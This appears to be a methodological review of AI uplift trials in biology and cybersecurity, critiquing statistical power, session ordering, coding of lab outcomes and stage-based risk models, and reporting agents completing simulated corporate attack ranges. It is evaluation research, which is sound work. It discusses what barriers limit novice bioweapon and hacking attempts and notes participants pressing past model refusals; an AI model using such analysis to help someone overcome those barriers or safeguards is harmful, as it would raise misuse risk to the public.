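| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
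| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

They expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, by 27 points. Much of that task is working out on a computer which pieces fit together, but it was the only task on which the AI arm did worse. They expected AI to help least with growing cells, where the observed gain was the largest.

Under the assumed success rates, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3, given the 6.6% success rate observed in the internet-only arm. Those ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% in the AI arm, so the trial would have missed a near doubling of the success rate about two times in three. With five successes in the internet-only arm, the AI arm needed at least 13 for a significant result. Detecting a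 rise from 6.6% to 12% with 90% power would take about 490 people per arm.

Other people's expectations were also too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. At those rates, the trial would have had roughly 75% power.

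The 17 virologists in the survey made the highest forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are uncertain because the groups were small. The virologists may have underestimated how hard the work is for someone without their training, but that would not explain why all the groups overestimated AI's contribution.

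Most forecasters did not change their risk estimates much after seeing the results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI arm succeeded, against 5% of the internet-only arm. Their median estimate in that case rose only to 0.7%, presumably because they thought an attacker would face many obstacles besides the tasks in the trial.

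Forecasters expected modest progress if the trial were repeated. Their median forecast for the AI arm's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Another trial of the same size would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11%. The forecasts may be too low, since AI progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' expectations.

### Pooling the five tasks

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together using a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model estimates the effect of AI on each task while assuming that the effects are similar, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws partly on results from the other tasks. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability.

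Under the statistical model, AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical new task of the same kind by an estimated 1.42. The model gives a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and a probability of about 86% that it is above 1.

For the three core tasks combined, the statistical model's estimate of the ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the AI arm did better on four of the five tasks and, under the model, its poor result on the main outcome was partly due to chance. From a success rate of 6.6%, a ratio of 1.32 would give 8.7%, and a ratio of 2.35 would give about 15%.

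The pooled analysis makes a very large effect unlikely and a modest benefit more likely than not. It is less persuasive than a prespecified test because the researchers turned to it after low success rates had weakened the main analysis. It also generalises from only five tasks. If AI helps with growing cells but hinders assembling DNA, an average across the two would not accurately describe its effect on either task.

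### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

Success and failure are coarse measures when most people fail. Someone who completes every step but the last gets the same result as someone who never starts. The researchers therefore divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting a task to meeting its pass mark, and counted how many people in each arm completed each step. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them, and the exception was the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary.)

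Everyone who completes a later step has also completed the earlier ones, so an advantage at the start of a task can persist to the end without further help from the assistant. It would therefore be badly wrong to treat the steps as 22 independent coin tosses, which would produce a result at least this lopsided in favour of AI about once in 180,000 trials.

Suppose that 80 of 100 people with AI and 60 of 100 without it manage to order parts for the water pump. After that, the assistant makes no difference, and three-quarters of the people who complete one step also complete the next:

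| Step | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Orders parts | 60 | 80 |
| Removes the old seal | 45 | 60 |
| Fits the new seal | 34 | 45 |
| Passes the pressure test | 25 | 34 |

The AI arm is ahead at all four steps, but the assistant helped at only one. The 22 laboratory steps also involve the same 153 people, so if the AI arm happened to include a few more of the capable participants, they could have put it ahead on several tasks.

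A better analysis uses the furthest step each person reached on each task. Hong and colleagues did this with a model that estimates whether AI access raised the odds of getting further. Across four tasks, the estimated probability that it did ranged from about 81% to 96%. These estimates summarize the evidence more fairly than 21 out of 22. They suggest that AI probably helped people get further, but they don't show at which steps it helped. Comparing success rates only among people who reached a given step wouldn't show this either, because those people may differ between the two arms.

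The count also depends on where the researchers placed the steps. They preregistered an intermediate milestone for each task, and ten people in each arm reached the one for virus production. The list of 22 steps used a lower pass mark at a similar point in that task, and the AI arm was ahead by that measure.

### Faster searches and wrong choices

When assembling DNA, the AI arm requested materials sooner than the internet-only arm but chose the correct ones about as often. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect designs and recommended the wrong materials for this task, whereas participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells.

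*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a later analysis, by the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, of the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It suggests that the original analysis counted too many requests for materials as correct. Of the 77 people in that arm, 60 had requested materials for the task, and the original analysis had coded 56 of those requests as correct. Twelve of the 60 eventually succeeded. By that coding, nearly everyone who made a request appeared to have found the right information, and 44 of the 56 had then failed in the laboratory.

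But many people had requested several options, only some of which were right, and the original coding counted such a request as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues instead determined from the notebooks what each person had used in their last attempt. By that measure, 33 people had made the right choice, but four of them had then used an unsuitable method, leaving 29 whose choice and method could have worked.

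The two ways of coding the same 60 people give very different pictures of the task:

| | Original coding | Coding by what people used |
|---|---|---|
| Had the right information | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Succeeded, among those with the right information | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |
| Expected success if everyone had the right information | 21% | 41% |
| Expected success if nobody failed at the bench | 93% | 48% |
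| Share of failures due to information gathering | 2% | 27% |

The figure of 12 out of 56 understates hands-on skill because it includes people whose materials would have made even a skilled technician fail. Counting only the 29 people who could have succeeded removes those failures. The last row calculates the failure share as (F − G) ÷ F, where F is the share of the 60 people who failed (80%) and G is the failure rate expected if all 60 had the right information.

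That share is only 27%, although 31 of the 48 people who failed had made a wrong choice or used a wrong method. Most of those 31 would probably still have failed at the lab work even with the right information.

These estimates assume that the 31 would have done as well at the bench as the 29 did. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or able, in which case 41% is too high a success rate for the others. Using the last attempt could introduce a similar bias. Someone who used the right materials but failed because of poor technique might then switch to the wrong ones, and this would count as a failure of information. On the other hand, people who had the right information from the start would have had more time to practise. The 41% is also imprecise, since a 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 29 runs from about 26% to 59%.

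The counts cover only the AI arm, so they help explain its failures but do not measure uplift. To measure uplift, researchers would have to apply the same coding to the internet-only arm, where 14 people succeeded at the task. The assistant would appear to have improved selection if 20 people in that arm had used a workable choice and method, but to have worsened it if 40 had, and either number is compatible with 14 successes.

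### Tacit knowledge or wrong information

The recoding is relevant to a long-running dispute about what prevents novices from misusing biology. Some people think the main barrier is tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily provide. Others think novices can learn the necessary skills and that wrong or missing information is a larger part of the problem. If the second view is right, more accurate models could produce much more uplift.

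Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that finding instructions is not the hard part of building a biological weapon, because published protocols have existed for decades. Biologists learn through repetition under a mentor, much as plumbers and surgeons do. A beginner who reads an instruction to work gently does not know how gently, and may ruin a sample without knowing why. Every step requires small judgements like this, so a novice has many chances to fail.

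Olvera cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with large funds and a team of specialists, whose attempted biological attack harmed nobody. The example shows that money and general scientific training are not enough. It is weaker evidence that the cult failed for lack of tacit knowledge, because some of its mistakes were errors of judgement that a well-informed adviser might have caught.

Jia and colleagues respond that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole protocol reliably and years to learn to diagnose new kinds of failure. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest routes to misuse may not require it. Some knowledge that experts rarely write down could also be put into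 words, and an AI assistant might then be able to pass it on.

The laboratory trial's results partly support both sides. Within eight weeks and without a teacher, more than three-quarters of the internet-only arm learned to measure small volumes accurately, and more than half learned to grow cells. This fits the timescale given by Jia and colleagues. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to handle liquids properly, but the participants who succeeded at the warm-up needed a median of eight attempts without AI and five with it, though the two standards of success may differ. The assistant may even have helped people learn this manual skill.

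However, 17 of the 29 people who had a workable choice and method for assembling DNA still failed. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may convey practical technique better than text does. If so, tacit knowledge is an obstacle, but free videos can partly overcome it for people in either arm.

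Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports the view of Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The same article describes working out why an experiment failed as a skill nobody can learn from a textbook alone. Such troubleshooting is hard to classify as either information gathering or hands-on skill, because an experienced biologist learns it at the bench but can often explain the answer in words. Models do well on written troubleshooting questions, and Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices on such tests. In a laboratory, though, the novice must first notice what matters and describe it to the model.

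For assembling DNA, lack of correct information and failures at the bench appear to be barriers of similar size. Under the new coding, giving everyone the right information would raise success from 20% to about 41%, while removing every bench failure would raise it to about 48%. The uncertainty in the counts is much larger than this difference. Rodriguez and colleagues are therefore right that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier and that more accurate models could produce more uplift. However, their counts do not show that information was the main barrier, even on a task that involved an unusual amount of computer work. Growing cells and producing a virus would need separate analyses.

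To test whether failures come from information gathering or from a lack of technique, a trial could randomly assign participants to receive correct written information, a short practical course, both or neither. The information group would show how many failures correct information prevents, and the course group how many practical training prevents. The group given both would show whether people who receive one kind of help still fail for lack of the other. Adding a group using an AI assistant could then show how much of the benefit of correct information the assistant provides.

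### Repeating the trial

The trial's result may change as models and users improve. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, noted in a post for METR (2026) that a trial measures the model and its users together. About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more images did better at growing cells, so it is unclear how much the missing images mattered. Other developers may also take months to build tools that make a model easier to use in a laboratory. The trial could therefore understate what the same models would later help people do, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

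The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since benchmarks can cost a similar amount. He estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the laboratory and participants are in place.

Speed is a harder problem, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't take them back if a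 later trial reveals a danger.

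## Cyber trials, where the target system checks the result

In a cyber trial, participants try to break into a computer system, or to find or repair a flaw in a program. They spend much of their time gathering information by surveying an unfamiliar system, reading its documentation and working out which possible weaknesses are real. They usually work on a practice range, an isolated network of computers where mistakes harm nobody outside the trial.

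Many cyber trials use capture the flag, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The designers hide a short piece of text, the flag, where only someone who has solved the challenge should be able to read it. Submitting the flag proves success, and software records the time. Researchers don't need a panel of experts to judge whether a plan would have worked, and participants soon find out whether what they read was true.

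### Errors that cost minutes

In the laboratory trial, a wrong choice of materials might not show for days. On a practice range, someone can often test an idea within minutes and drop it if it fails. Suppose a participant needs one correct setting to get any further. Each idea from a search engine has a 10% chance of being right, and each idea from an assistant has a 30% chance. If the ideas are independent and the system always shows whether one worked, the chance of success after *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that one idea is right:

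| Attempts allowed | Internet only | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 32 points |
| 6 | 47% | 88% | 41 points |
| 30 | 96% | about 100% | 4 points |

If an assistant is wrong 70% of the time, most participants who rely on it will fail when they have only one attempt, as in a written plan. With six attempts, most will succeed. With 30, the internet-only arm succeeds nearly as often, and the assistant mainly saves time, because people need an average of just over three attempts with it and ten without it.

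Real feedback is less helpful than this. A system may reject an attempt without showing why, and a model may keep producing versions of the same wrong idea.

Failed attempts also have milder consequences on most practice ranges than on a real network, where someone may be watching. If a defender locked intruders out after two failures, the second row of the table would apply, however much time the intruders had. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) recommends adding active defenders to practice ranges, but notes that this costs much more and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill.

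### Phases, times and hints

Few novices finish a whole attack, so researchers also record how far each person gets. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's security tests for its Llama 3 models, divided an attack into four phases: surveying the network, finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges. It measured how many phases people completed and how long they took to move from one to the next.

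Average time per completed phase can make a helpful assistant look harmful, because people who get further face harder phases. Someone working alone might finish the first phase in 10 minutes and then get stuck. With an assistant, the same person might finish the first phase in 6 minutes and the second in 40. Their average rises from 10 minutes to 23, although they finished the first phase faster and completed an extra one. Researchers should therefore compare times on the same phase and keep people who never finish it in the analysis.

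Survival analysis, a method from medical research, does this. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, plan to use it in a study of people repairing software. At each moment, the method compares how quickly the people still working in each condition finish. A hazard ratio of 2 would mean that, among people still working at any given minute, those with the assistant finish at twice the rate of those without it. Someone who runs out of time counts as unfinished at the limit, so researchers don't need to guess when that person would have succeeded.

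Researchers can also ration hints and count them. A hint supplies a missing piece of information, so the number a person uses roughly measures how much they could not find. Suppose half of each arm completes a challenge, but people in the internet-only arm use four hints on average and people in the AI arm use one. The completion rates alone would show no uplift. For a fair comparison, both arms need the same hints, written in advance and available after the same wait. Researchers should also report how many people succeeded without hints, because generous hints can replace the help an assistant would have given.

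### Solutions already online

Players often publish their solutions after a hacking competition. If a trial reuses an old challenge, a participant may find the full answer with one search, which raises success in the internet-only arm and hides uplift. A model may also have learned the solution in training, which would exaggerate uplift. Both can happen in the same trial, and researchers can't assume that the errors cancel.

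Wan and colleagues acknowledge the training problem in tests of whether models can discover vulnerabilities, and cite automatically generating new test programs as one remedy. New challenges also protect a human trial, but they may leave out a realistic part of the work, because an attacker facing a known vulnerability can read about it online. Participants should be able to find that kind of documentation but not a walkthrough of the exact challenge, and researchers can check the search logs to see which they found.

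Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed standardised task libraries as one remedy for measurement problems. In cybersecurity, a shared library would make trials easier to compare until its solutions leaked. Keeping some tasks secret and replacing tasks regularly would slow the leak.

### Meta's 2024 trial and the order of its sessions

Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the others had technical backgrounds but did not specialize in security. Everyone first spent an hour on a challenge without a language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, and the researchers encouraged them to use Llama 3 405B. Search engines were available as the baseline. The challenges ran on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for hacking exercises.

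| Change in the session with Llama 3 | Phases completed | Time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 minutes 12 seconds less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 minute 44 seconds less |

None of the novices completed every phase of a challenge, even with the model. Wan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in success rates and called the uplift negligible. But they gave no confidence intervals for these changes, and they acknowledged elsewhere that the study could detect only large effects. With 31 novices, each compared with themselves, a trial has 80% power only if the average gain is at least about half the standard deviation of the individual changes. If that standard deviation were one phase, the model would have had to add an average of about half a phase per person. The trial is therefore weak evidence that Llama 3 made no difference.

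The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. The session with AI always came second, so the results can't separate the model's effect from the effects of practice or tiredness. Suppose an hour's practice alone would have raised the novices' output by 10%. The model would then have added only about 11%, since 1.22 ÷ 1.10 is 1.11. If practice alone would have raised output by 22%, the model added nothing. If tiredness would have lowered output by 10%, the model added about 36%.

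Practice could also explain why novices appeared to gain and experts did not. A novice learns a lot from an hour on an unfamiliar kind of challenge, while an expert has already done many like it. A second session could therefore produce much the same pattern without any help from the model.

Wan and colleagues listed learning from the first session as a possible confounder, along with time pressure when the second session ran into participants' meetings. They also noted that some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model because they wanted observers to have its complete output. In one exchange that the paper reproduces, Llama 3 took 37 seconds to write an answer. At that rate, waiting for 20 answers would take about 12 minutes of the hour.

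*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises AI companies' uplift studies, including Meta's, for small samples and missing control conditions. Meta's trial had a session without AI, but Meta didn't randomise the order of the sessions or include a group that worked without AI in both.

### Randomised trials with newer models

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating systems and software vulnerabilities. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an operation from start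 to finish.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but the trial was too small to establish it. If novices made up half the participants, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 20 points on either side of that estimate. The interval around the 13-point difference between novices and technical participants would extend about 30 points on either side, so the trial provides little evidence that AI helped novices more.

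Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. This explanation is plausible for a task that depends on information gathering. A novice may not know what kind of system they are looking at or what to type into a search engine, and an assistant can answer a vague question about either.

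Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were also not significant, and the people who finished may differ between the arms. Half of the people with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI arm, needed at least three follow-up requests, which slowed them down. The trial therefore estimates the effect of models with working safeguards, and the same models might have helped more without them.

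Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, found clearer evidence of uplift on the narrower task of working out what an unfamiliar program does. The 24 novices and 24 experts each studied two programs in random order, one of them, chosen at random, with a language model. The researchers built both programs for the study, which reduced the risk that solutions had already been published, and compared the programs' complexity, which reduced the risk that one task was harder than the other.

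Participants could read a reconstruction of each program's code but could not run the program, so they lacked the quick feedback that most cyber trials provide. The study had to rely on written explanations instead. Two researchers independently scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed completely on 82 of the 96.

The main outcome was an understanding rate, the score divided by the minutes spent. With a language model, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of about 98% before rounding (P = 0.03). Experts' rate did not change significantly. A rate favors people who stop early. Someone who scores 6 in 90 minutes understands far more than someone who scores 2 in 20 minutes, but has a lower rate (0.07 versus 0.10). Researchers who use this outcome should therefore also report scores and times separately.

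The models seem to have been most useful for recognising things that other people had already documented, which is close to what a very good search engine would do for a novice who knew what to search for. When a part of the program implemented a well-known algorithm, the models named it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. The paper calls this difference significant but prints P = 0.4, possibly a misprint for 0.04. On the other parts, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, but this difference was not significant.

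### When the check misses the flaw

Automatic checking is only as reliable as the tests it uses. Someone repairing a vulnerable program may change it until the visible tests pass and still leave the flaw in place. Biolo and colleagues call this a fake fix. To catch it, they wrote hidden security tests that run once, when the participant submits the repair. A repair counts as secure only if it passes both the visible and the hidden tests.

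Biolo and colleagues plan a study of 60 freelance developers and report a small pilot. After two training tasks, each developer will repair four programs, two with a language model and two without. Half will use the model on the first and third programs, and the others on the second and fourth. Each task has a 30-minute limit. Developers may search the web in both conditions, so the comparison estimates what the model adds to ordinary research. The researchers expect developers to make repairs faster with the model but produce more fake fixes.

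The pilot involved eight doctoral students, who had 20 minutes per task:

| Pilot result, 16 repairs per condition | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Secure repair | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fix | 2 | 0 |

Both fake fixes came from people working without the model, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But if the model made no difference and the 32 repairs were independent, both would fall in that condition about 24% of the time by chance, so the pilot can't settle whether the model affects the number of fake fixes. The average time was lower with the model even though more attempts ran out of time, which shows why a trial needs to measure a second outcome besides speed. Security teams need to know how long a secure repair takes more than how long it takes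 to submit one.

Biolo and colleagues extended the time limit to 30 minutes because many students had reached the old one. They also disabled copying and pasting in the condition without the model, to stop people from consulting a chatbot. This may introduce a new bias, because developers often copy code from documentation. If only one group has to retype it, the model will appear to save more time than it does.

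### What competitions can't show

Hacking competitions attract far more people than trials do, but the players choose how to compete. Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges, in November 2025. Its report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (March 2026), compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. The report calls the event the largest controlled comparison of its kind but describes no random assignment.

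About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The report also gives two headline figures for the AI teams' advantage, a solve rate 3.2 times as high and one 70% higher. The 70% figure covers only teams that solved at least one challenge, whose average solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without. Excluding teams that solved nothing understates the AI teams' advantage, because a larger share of the human-only teams solved nothing. With those teams included, the AI teams' average solve rate is about 2.7 times that of the human-only teams.

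Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how Hack The Box calculated the higher figure. It worked out a ratio for each challenge and averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to challenges that few people solve. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human teams solve them 40% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 1.5 and 5, which average 3.25, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is about 1.6 times as high as the human teams'.

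Even a well-chosen ratio would not measure uplift here, because teams chose whether to use AI. Some human-only teams may also have used it secretly. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* discusses AI misuse by players, which makes this a realistic possibility.

The comparison of the best teams is also uneven, because there were eight times as many human-only teams as AI teams, and the best of a larger group tends to score higher even when the groups are equally able. This could explain why the top human team solved all 36 challenges and the top AI team 32, a result from which the organiser concluded that elite humans keep an edge. The claim that AI teams in the top 5% worked about four times as fast is based on roughly six AI teams.

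Reports differ on whether AI teams were faster than human teams across all the teams that solved challenges. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster by median time, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Both could be true if a few AI teams were very slow.

Comparing competitions over time does not solve the problem. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 15 teams completed every challenge in its 2026 competition, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024, but warns that the number and mix of challenges changed. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares competition teams with a single novice, one of the researchers, who solved four of five challenges with an AI tool. Her result shows that this is possible, but a single case can't show how often it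 would happen or what she would have achieved without AI.

### Models that finish without a person

After the RAND trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on their own. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had worked for up to eight hours with chatbots available in August 2025 and almost never completed the harder challenges. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions without any real cyber knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process froze.

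The trial's results are still valid for 2025 chatbots, but they are no longer a good guide to what a novice could do with AI. If a person only has to start the agent, the success rate in the AI arm approaches the agent's own. Uplift then depends mostly on how many people succeed with the internet alone.

The reruns don't measure that uplift directly, because researchers operated the agent and no novices took part. A novice might fail to install it or give up when it froze. A new trial could randomly assign novices to use the internet alone, a chatbot or an agent. If novices with the agent did much worse than researchers had with it, the obstacle would be operating the tool.

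Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had made on the same target. Anyone running a trial should therefore rebuild the target before each attempt, or a later participant may get credit for someone else's work.

Isolated challenges don't require linking many findings together. To test this, AISI built a practice range called "The Last Ones" that simulates a 32-step corporate attack. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The same model completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10.

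Running a model repeatedly costs much less than recruiting people, but ten runs is still a small sample. If 6 of 10 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%, and if 3 succeed, it is about 7% to 65%. More runs would narrow these intervals but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network. AISI also reports progress against the amount of text a model processes, and a limit on that amount serves the same purpose as a time limit in a human trial.

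Counting steps can give a different impression from counting completed attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart from July 2026, which tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, on a 32-step range. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about 60% of the leading American models' average of 28.5, but it finished only once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. A report needs both figures because a model that often stops halfway has still collected a lot of information about the network.

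An autonomous run has no internet-only arm. The estimate that an expert would need about 20 hours for the 32-step range gives a sense of its difficulty, but doesn't show how many novices would finish with ordinary tools. Researchers can get a human comparison by giving agents tasks that people have already attempted. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) does this with the two programs from the study by Basque and colleagues, using the earlier participants' records as the human reference. Reusing records this way can avoid recruiting a new comparison group for every model, provided that the original participants and their tools still match the question.

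## Estimating uplift for each stage and combining the stages

Many participants in uplift trials make progress without finishing, but decisions about risk usually depend on how many people finish. Risk modellers try to connect progress to completion by dividing a task into stages, each with its own input, output and test of success, and then combining the estimates for each stage. Such estimates are scarce. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common risk limits for AI companies but could not set a numerical limit for biology, partly because they lacked estimates of uplift at each stage.

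### The success model

If someone has to pass every stage to succeed, then for a task with three stages:

overall success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Here *p*₁ is the share of people who pass the first stage, and each later *p* is the share who pass that stage among those who passed all the earlier ones. This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact when the rates are defined this way.

Suppose a task has two search stages and one execution stage. People with only the internet pass each search stage 50% of the time, and people who also have an assistant pass each one 80% of the time. Both groups pass the execution stage 10% of the time.

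internet-only arm: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5%

AI arm: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 6.4%

The risk ratio is 2.56, but the gain is only 3.9 percentage points. The ratio is the product of the stage ratios (1.6 × 1.6 × 1), so the success rate of execution doesn't affect it. That rate does limit the gain, since even perfect searching would raise overall success only to 10%. If execution succeeded 90% of the time, the same help with searching would raise overall success from 22.5% to 57.6%, a gain of 35.1 points with the same ratio.

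Improvements to the weakest stage have the largest effect. Raising execution from 10% to 20% would double overall success, while raising one search stage from 50% to 80% would multiply it by 1.6. Dividing the total gain in percentage points among the stages is harder, because each stage's share depends on the order in which the improvements are counted. Improving one search stage adds 1.5 points if the other is still at 50%, but 2.4 points if the other has already reached 80%.

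A stage may also offer more than one route. Suppose someone can identify the right seal for the pump from a manual, which works 50% of the time, or a forum, which works 60% of the time. If the routes are independent and people can try both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%. An assistant that raises the manual route's success rate to 80% raises the stage's to 92%. The ratio is 1.6 for the manual route but 1.15 for the stage.

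Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber attacks from required steps and alternative routes of this kind. They estimated the effects of AI from the judgements of experts and of language models playing experts, not from trials. In some models they set the success rate of reconnaissance (surveying the target) at 100%, because an attack could not begin without it. They reflected the quality of the reconnaissance in the success rates of later steps.

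That choice keeps the arithmetic simple but hides the contribution of information gathering. In the models, AI appeared to help most with gaining entry, running code on the target and causing the final damage. Some of that help may come from better information about the target, so the result is not evidence that AI does little for reconnaissance.

### The time model

Speed combines differently, because the times for successive stages add up. Let *f* be the share of the original time that goes to searching, and *s* the factor by which the assistant speeds it up. Then:

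overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

If searching takes 70% of the time and becomes five times faster, the whole task takes 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44 of the original time, so it is about 2.3 times faster. If searching becomes ten times faster, the whole task is still only about 2.7 times faster. Even an instant search would make the task only about 3.3 times faster, because the other 30% of the work remains. This limit is called Amdahl's law.

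The assistant can also add work, such as checking its answers. If checking takes a tenth of the original time, the overall speed-up falls from 2.3 to about 1.9. The formula also assumes that people finish one stage before starting the next. In the laboratory trial, participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so Hong and colleagues treated time to completion as a sign of overall efficiency rather than a measure of speed on one task.

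Time saved at one stage can raise success at another. Suppose a repair has a 40-hour limit, and people spend 28 hours searching and 12 hours on one attempt at execution. An assistant that cuts the search to 5.6 hours leaves 34.4 hours, enough for two full attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of success at execution rises from 10% to 19%, even though the assistant did not help with execution.

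### Why the people who reach a stage are not comparable

Researchers could use an ordinary trial to estimate the rates for the success model by counting how many people reached each stage and how many of those passed it, then comparing the arms. This works for the first stage, because everyone reaches it, but the comparison can be badly wrong at later stages.

Suppose each arm has 100 people, of whom 20 are strong and 80 are weak. Strong people always pass the search stage. Weak people pass it half the time with AI and never without AI. Strong people pass the execution stage 50% of the time and weak people 10% of the time, with or without AI.

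| | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong people who reach execution | 20 | 20 |
| Weak people who reach execution | 0 | 40 |
| Strong people who succeed | 10 | 10 |
| Weak people who succeed | 0 | 4 |
| **Total successes** | **10** | **14** |
| **Success among those who reach execution** | **50%** | **23%** |

The assistant made nobody perform worse, and total successes rose from 10 to 14. But the success rate among participants who reached execution fell from 50% to 23%, because the assistant brought 40 weak participants to a stage that only strong participants reached without it. A researcher who looked only at the last row might wrongly conclude that AI makes people worse at execution.

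The product formula still gives the right totals (0.2 × 0.5 = 10% and 0.6 × 0.23 = 14%). But it is wrong to read each factor as AI's effect on its stage, because the ratio of 0.47 at execution reflects a change in who reached that stage.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that a treatment that improves survival can keep more weak patients alive, which makes survivors in the treated and control groups hard to compare. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains that the groups can differ in this way even if the treatment changes nobody's outcome. It also identifies settings in which researchers can recover a valid effect without measuring the traits that cause the problem. These settings require the treatment's influence on who reaches the stage to be independent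 of the mechanisms involving other causes of the outcome. This independence is hard to assume when people's own skill affects how much help they get from an assistant.

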